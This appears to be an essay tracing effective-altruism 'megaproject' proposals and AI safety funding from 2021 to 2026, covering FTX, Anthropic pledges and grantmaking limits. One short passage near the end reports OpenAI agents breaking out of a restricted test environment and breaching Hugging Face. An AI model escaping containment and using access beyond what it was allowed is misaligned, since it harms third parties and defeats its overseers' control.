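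Gooen wanted people to start small and expand what worked, as Silicon Valley does, and he thought most of the suggested projects could grow gradually. He worried much less about whether a project would end up costing $100 million or $1 billion than about having to commit the money before anyone knew whether the plan was sound. Few people disagreed. One commenter said they had always read Young's question this way, and pointed out that GiveDirectly had not started with $100 million a year.

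The advice suits some proposals better than others. A team running a surveillance programme can begin with 100 samples a day and learn from them. A sealed bunker protects nobody until it is finished, though a team could still test cheaper parts of the plan, such as how well people cope with long confinement.

### The later lists

Grimm and colleagues continued Young's list in December 2021. They did not expect every idea to do as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly or clean energy research, and they said which ones they doubted. One suggestion was to copy Germany's Max Planck Society, which had 86 research institutes and a budget of €2.5 billion, or about €30 million each. Three to five similar institutes on EA topics would cost roughly €90 million to €150 million a year, about the size Todd wanted. They thought the main obstacle to a large think tank might be a lack of trusted senior people.

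They also took up a suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill to buy a coal mine and leave the coal in the ground. This would slightly reduce emissions, but the main purpose was to save easily reached fuel for survivors rebuilding after a collapse of civilisation. A lease might cost as little as $7.8 million, but the contract required the holder to extract a certain amount of coal, so leaving it in the ground would cost much more.

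Snyder-Beattie and Alley's biosecurity list was narrower and more popular, with 426 points on the Forum to 131 for Young's question. They had not investigated the details thoroughly, but they thought most of the projects could each reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by more than 1% in relative terms, or at least 0.01 percentage points if the risk over the next century were 1%. Besides early detection and refuges, they wanted protective suits that were comfortable and cheap enough for the US government to buy 100 million of them. They also suggested ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with four staff and no verification system.

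The pair left out medical countermeasures as a general project area because some of that research could help people engineer viruses. Suits and shelters are relatively safe to discuss in public. One reader wondered why a list like this had taken so long, and suspected that fear of spreading dangerous information had discouraged people from working in the field. Alley doubted that explanation, and another commenter said that researchers had still been building their understanding. The pair described the same shortage as Todd, writing that "Executive talent might be the biggest constraint" because other staff and money are hard to use without it.

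In June 2022 two researchers published a list of project ideas for animal welfare and lowered the threshold to $10 million a year. About 2,000 organisations working against factory farming were spending just over $200 million a year in total, and 85% had budgets under $1 million. A single project on Todd's scale would have cost about half as much as all of them spent together.

The animal list shows how hard it can be for a project to be both large and cost-effective. Donors could spend $100 million subsidizing Beyond Meat's plant-based products, which then cost $7.70 a kilogram, to match the $1.50 wholesale price of chicken. That would cover about 16,000 tonnes, or 0.013% of the world's annual poultry production. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop using eggs from caged hens had cost under $40 million and committed the industry to changes costing $4 billion to $10 billion. Donors would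 have needed at least 100 times as much money to pay for those changes directly, which is another reason why good advocacy groups stay small.

A commenter asked how a list of animal megaprojects differed from an ordinary list of promising projects, since almost any charity might grow if it found something that worked. The commenter thought it would be more useful to ask how quickly each project's returns would fall as it received more money. The compilers replied that they had tried to do this by dropping ideas that could use only a few million dollars, and that few animal charities could both expand and stay cost-effective. They had not yet estimated the returns for the remaining ideas.

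### Large impact, not large spending

By January 2022 Michael Aird was worried enough about the enthusiasm for large projects to write *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*. He thought 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had probably done enough good to justify megaproject-scale spending, and that their far lower cost made them even better. He argued that people should be ambitious about impact and merely willing, rather than eager, to spend a lot to achieve it.

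Aird still wanted people to look for megaprojects. Many things worth doing are expensive, and years of focusing on efficiency had left expensive ideas largely unexplored. Running one large project also teaches skills useful for the next. When a commenter argued that doubling a project's cost-effectiveness was "literally the same" as doubling its budget, Aird replied that doubling the budget would use twice as much money and staff, leaving less for other projects.

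Another comment under Aird's post gives the calculation behind the earlier example, in which a movement with $2 billion gains about 17% by finding a second scalable project. The correct figure is about 13%. The movement can always buy one unit of good for $2,000, so $100 million buys 50,000 units. The second project produces 200,000 units for the same price, which adds 150,000 to a total of about 1.15 million. The commenter's total was 49,500 units too high, apparently because it left out nearly all of the second project's cost.

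The same example includes a project that costs $1 billion and produces 300,000 units. It is the largest project, but nobody should fund it, because the money would otherwise buy 500,000 units. More recently, *Exploring big goal projects* similarly argues for choosing a well-defined goal before deciding how much to spend. Its example is Coefficient Giving's effort to reduce the harm lead does to health in 50 countries.

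### What people started

Outside AI, the documented efforts started small. In reply to Grimm and colleagues, a representative of EA Funds, which makes grants to EA projects, offered an initial $30,000 to $500,000 for good pilots. The top of that range was one two-hundredth of Todd's annual figure, though projects that followed Gooen's advice would also start small.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory was hiring by June 2022, when a Google employee announced on the Forum that they were leaving to join it. The EA Forum's *Megaprojects* page also lists the launch of a bioweapons shelter project that month and a weekend meeting on shelters planned for August. Later work on shelters included an architect's dissertation and a December 2024 estimate that materials for one might cost as little as $10,000 per person. For 100 people that would be $1 million, far less than the earlier figures, but it covers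 only materials, not labour or other costs.

Interest in the word "megaproject" faded quickly. Of the 28 posts on the EA Forum page, 17 date from 2022 and only one from after May 2023. By April 2023 the genre was familiar enough that *Some lesser known megaproject ideas* parodied it, proposing to genetically engineer octopuses to be more intelligent, partly so that they could succeed humanity if it died out.

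The gaps in biosecurity remained after the term "megaproject" fell out of use. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, by a member of the team that Snyder-Beattie now leads at Coefficient Giving, still includes stockpiles of protective equipment. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues had ranked such stockpiles among their less effective ideas, partly because some governments already had them. The newer list also includes the need for someone to headhunt project leaders.

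## The money and AI safety organisations, 2021 to 2026

In the Forum thread of August 2021, one commenter listed AI safety as a megaproject but noted, "We're doing this one already," and added that the main groups might be unable to use more money. Someone replied that Redwood Research, a charity doing technical safety work, seemed keenest to grow. Even if the existing groups could not use more, this person thought, funders should look for other ways to expand a field that was tiny compared with the companies making AI more capable.

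### What the thread proposed for AI safety

One much-discussed idea was to spend $100 million a year on information security. A funder would hire perhaps ten of the world's best experts to protect organisations that held dangerous technical knowledge. One commenter proposed a related plan to design secure chips, an operating system and compilers from scratch, and estimated that it would cost $30 million a year, less than a third of Todd's threshold. That would pay for thirty leading designers at $500,000 each and fifty other staff at $300,000 each.

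Some readers doubted that money could buy this kind of safety. Secure chips do little for someone who runs insecure applications on them, and staff working under strict rules can't use their ordinary phones and software. One reader had heard from contacts in American and Israeli security work that no feasible budget would keep out a determined major government. One supporter of the idea also kept hearing from organisations that wanted to hire a security specialist but couldn't find a good one.

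Another answer proposed $100 million a year in prizes for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Judges would assess how much closer each entry had brought researchers to reading the thoughts and goals of a human-level AI. A prize fund needs few staff of its own, but it needs enough researchers to enter and judges who can agree on how to measure that progress.

Research on aligning large models, or getting them to do what people intend, looked easier to expand because even a few researchers can spend a lot on computing power. The person who suggested this research thought it could use $100 million or more if researchers trained their own large models. This seemed to be the plan at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees had founded that year.

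Anthropic had just raised $124 million in a single investment round, and one commenter thought it "might be the most recent EA megaproject". To match Todd's annual rate, Anthropic would have had to spend it all within about 15 months. The company soon grew far beyond that scale. It is much less clear that it spent the money cost-effectively, as Todd's definition also required. One early investor later said that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much without that investor or Moskovitz, in which case their money changed little. Critics also think the company has sped up the race to build powerful AI. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

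In a less popular answer in the thread, one commenter suggested investing in AI companies to influence their decisions, and noted that this could also be profitable. This was closer to what happened next. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

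A shortage of people was the limit for everything except computing power. AI safety lacked the ready-made research community that Todd saw in biosecurity, and the few people able to train newcomers were busy doing research. The shortage affected funders too. Open Philanthropy admitted in its review of 2024 that its spending on technical safety had grown too slowly, partly because it had struggled to hire qualified senior staff.

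### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, which invited proposals for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This was very close to what Todd had asked for. The fund lasted nine months. A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* put its total awards at about $150 million to $200 million, some of which went to bioscience firms with no clear connection to effective altruism. That total is about 1% of the $16.5 billion that Todd had attributed to the FTX team.

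Even this much money changed how people behaved. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes an April 2022 post, *The Vultures Are Circling*, which described applicants who boasted of faking an interest in the cause to get grants, and online groups for gaming the process. In several other popular posts that spring, people worried about waste, grift and appearances. The discussion had barely begun when FTX failed in November.

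The collapse left AI safety worse off than it had been before the Future Fund. A Forum commenter recalled that the fund had perhaps doubled the money available to the field, and that many people had left jobs they had held so that they could donate, and had started safety organisations. When the money vanished, more people were competing for the old amount, and the funding bar rose well above where it had been. The commenter guessed that hundreds of people might have made career decisions they would regret and find hard to reverse. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Todd's account of the bar.

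Some grantees also gave money back. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did so voluntarily, and Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, repaid some as part of a settlement. Another commenter thought the movement would have done better to save much of FTX's money. Someone replied that unspent grants were the easiest for FTX's creditors to recover, so saving them might have preserved very little.

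Todd's calculation of the overhang, which subtracted members' salaries from the income on committed funds, comes out much lower without FTX:

2% × ($46.1 billion − $16.5 billion) − $225 million = $367 million a year

With FTX included and no rounding, the same formula gives $697 million, so the collapse removed nearly half of the overhang, not counting other donors' losses. Replacing the salaries in the formula with the movement's actual spending of $420 million a year leaves only $172 million for all causes together. Longtermist work probably lost proportionately more, because it had relied more on FTX.

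### Todd's later view of AI safety funding

80,000 Hours later added links at the top of Todd's 2021 estimate, pointing to a brief update from August 2022 and to its May 2023 changes of advice. The original table and total are still there.

His view of AI safety had changed more than the page suggests. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which he first posted on the Forum in December 2024, Todd (2025) argued that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT and that funding had not kept pace. More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped supporting several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups connected with the rationality community. One of these groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was among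 the six large organisations on his 2021 list.

Todd guessed that organisations in the neglected categories could approach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, and he estimated that these organisations faced a funding bar there 1.5 to 3 times as high. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, but it gave more than $19 million and still left funding gaps.

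The funding gaps he described were small. He would have been happy to see SecureBio, which works on biological risks, receive $1 million instead of $250,000, and a programme for high-school students needed another $1 million. His whole list was meant to show roughly what a donor could do with $10 million. He had called for $100 million projects in 2021, but now recommended grants of about $1 million because a donor with different priorities from Good Ventures could do unusually well with them. He still expected that "scalable AI alignment efforts" might one day use large amounts of capital.

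None of the charities with known figures had come near $100 million a year by then, and the gap remained wide afterwards. Apollo Research, a European group that tests AI models, had a budget "in the millions". The Center for AI Safety and its political arm together received $2.7 million in the round Todd described, though they could have used more. Redwood, which a commenter had picked out for growth in 2021, won $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Even if Redwood spent the whole grant in one year, that would be only 37% of Todd's threshold.

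Redwood had influence without reaching the scale of a megaproject. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers did the work on site at OpenAI in six days.

### Pledges and available money in late 2026

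| Source | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $2 billion | Expected giving in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Planned spending in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion | Its 26% stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Pledge of 80% of their equity |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Planned gift of 5% of Anthropic's shares |

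The first two rows come from TNW and the third from Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). The last two use Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November, as Pollard reported. Only the first two rows show money for use this year. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is less than 1% of its stake, about the rate of spending that seemed low to Todd in 2021.

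Coefficient Giving alone now gives more than the $1 billion a year that Todd wanted the movement to reach. But about half of its giving in 2026 is a $1 billion allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities, an increase that Coefficient called a one-off surge. Much of the growth went to global health charities that could already expand, so that half did not require the new kinds of project Todd had called for. The other $1 billion has to cover everything else Coefficient supports, including animal welfare, biosecurity and AI.

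The founders' pledge has grown quickly on paper. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued it at $37.8 billion, a third of what it was worth by November. But the pledge isn't legally binding, and many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. One Forum commenter offered an even bet that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would give away less than $1 billion before June 2027, because rich people who promise large donations so often fail to make them. Others pointed out that Amodei had donated $10,000 to GiveWell's recommendations as a graduate student, which is good evidence that he was sincere in 2009 but little evidence of how fast he will give away billions.

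The amount that will go to AI safety is even harder to estimate. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one use for its benefit fund, and says that much of its safety research will stay inside the company. One writer guessed that 17% of the founders' equity would eventually pay for good AI safety work. At the offering price, that would be about $24 billion over an unknown number of years.

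Chuzeville (2026) tried to model the flow of money year by year in *AI safety philanthropic capital*. In his main scenario, AI safety receives $410 million in 2027 and has $6.84 billion available in 2028, when the founders and the OpenAI Foundation can both draw on their shares. The field can use only $920 million of this responsibly, and its capacity does not catch up with the funding until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has accumulated.

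Chuzeville presented this as a scenario rather than a forecast, and its starting point of $220 million in funding in 2025 is doubtful. The writer who made the 17% guess estimated that AI safety nonprofits would receive $1.6 billion in 2026, more than they could use in 2028 under Chuzeville's model. The $1.6 billion looks too high, since it includes $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving, more than Coefficient has left for all its causes after the GiveWell allocation. If the true figure is between the two estimates, the field may be able to absorb money faster than Chuzeville assumed. Even $920 million a year would pay for nine projects of the size Todd wanted.

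### New calls for ambitious projects

The prospect of this money revived the 2021 argument. Forum writers again urged people to found charities, and one thought the movement had orders of magnitude fewer organisations than it would need. Another proposed spending billions on films, advertising and elections, arguing that people in these industries already know how to spend on that scale, while the few thousand people in AI safety research do not. By this writer's figures, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000.

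That is a very large gap, but an industry's ability to absorb money is weak evidence that the money will change policy. *The AI Doc*, which the writer considered the field's biggest media project so far, sold about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. A commenter who liked the plan suggested asking for $1 million first, running trials for six months, and then returning with a proposal for $100 million. Gooen had given similar advice in 2021. Much of the new money would also be unavailable for elections. Good Ventures cannot contribute to political campaigns because it is a foundation, and Anthropic has ruled out political giving by its benefit fund.

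Buying computing power could absorb more money than any of this. The writer who estimated $1.6 billion for 2026 thinks AI safety charities will need only about $7 billion in present value before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would spend tens of billions on computing power during the rapid advance expected just before then, largely so that AI systems could do safety research. If this worked, it would end the shortage of trained people that has held the field back since 2021. The writer admits that few people have studied the idea, and that money may not buy enough computing power when it is needed.

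Other critics think it is too early to build for a windfall. One argued that organisations learn to handle large sums by handling smaller ones, and that a new lobbying group usually can't spend millions well in its first few years. Some preparation is possible without the windfall, though. Pollard describes how GiveDirectly used investments made in 2026 to stockpile cheap mobile phones, which recipients need to receive cash transfers. AI safety has no equivalent item to stockpile, though trained staff are probably the nearest.

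### Whether grantmaking can grow

By 2026 many people thought vetting was the most urgent of the shortages Todd had named in 2021. One Forum post estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did serious AI safety grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025, and that year it gave away more than $140 million, up from $40 million in 2024.

A grantmaker there reported that the team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants without lowering the good done per dollar. This suggests that worthwhile projects had gone unfunded because no one had assessed them. However, the team was judging its own grants, and many will take years to show results. Granting the $6.84 billion in Chuzeville's scenario would take about 150 investigators at the team's 2025 rate of about $47 million each. Hiring that many is conceivable, but it is much less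 likely that the last of them would find projects as good as the first three did.

Some writers propose paying for results, so that funding can grow without a matching growth in grantmaking staff. A funder names a goal, offers a large prize and lets anyone try. Their favourite example is the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, which led 26 teams to spend more than $100 million. Its goal, for a spacecraft to reach space twice in two weeks, was easy to check. For AI safety, someone would first have to find goals that are as easy to check and still worth $100 million. The 2021 proposal for interpretability prizes left this problem unsolved.

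*we need unhobbled donors* recommends a simpler response, which is for individuals who already have money to give quickly to neglected projects before the new wealth arrives. It predicts that this wealth will come slowly and unevenly. Todd made a similar case in 2024, when he thought the most urgent gaps would probably be better covered within a couple of years.

### Dependence on AI companies

Much of the funding for AI safety may soon come from people who own shares in the companies that safety groups examine. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Critics fear that grantees will avoid offending their donors, and that groups campaigning to pause AI development will get nothing. Transformer, which receives most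 of its funding from Coefficient Giving, found that organisations' policies on industry money differ widely. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI laboratories.

A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* proposed that organisations disclose how much they receive from people with large AI holdings and cap that money as a share of their budgets. The most sensitive groups would refuse major gifts from such donors. Donors without AI holdings could pay for scrutiny of AI, while Anthropic's employees funded other causes, such as malaria prevention. This would do more to protect METR's independence than to help the pause campaigners, who have too few willing donors of any sort.

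It would not remove the financial risk. TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for checking AI companies. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens at SecureBio, sees an important difference from FTX, which is that creditors could not claw back donations employees had made from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. Future donations would still disappear. 80,000 Hours advised individual donors in 2021 to hold investments unlike those of the movement's other donors, because the movement's wealth was so concentrated in Facebook and FTX. For Anthropic's employees, the same advice would mean selling some of their shares once they can and investing the proceeds outside AI.
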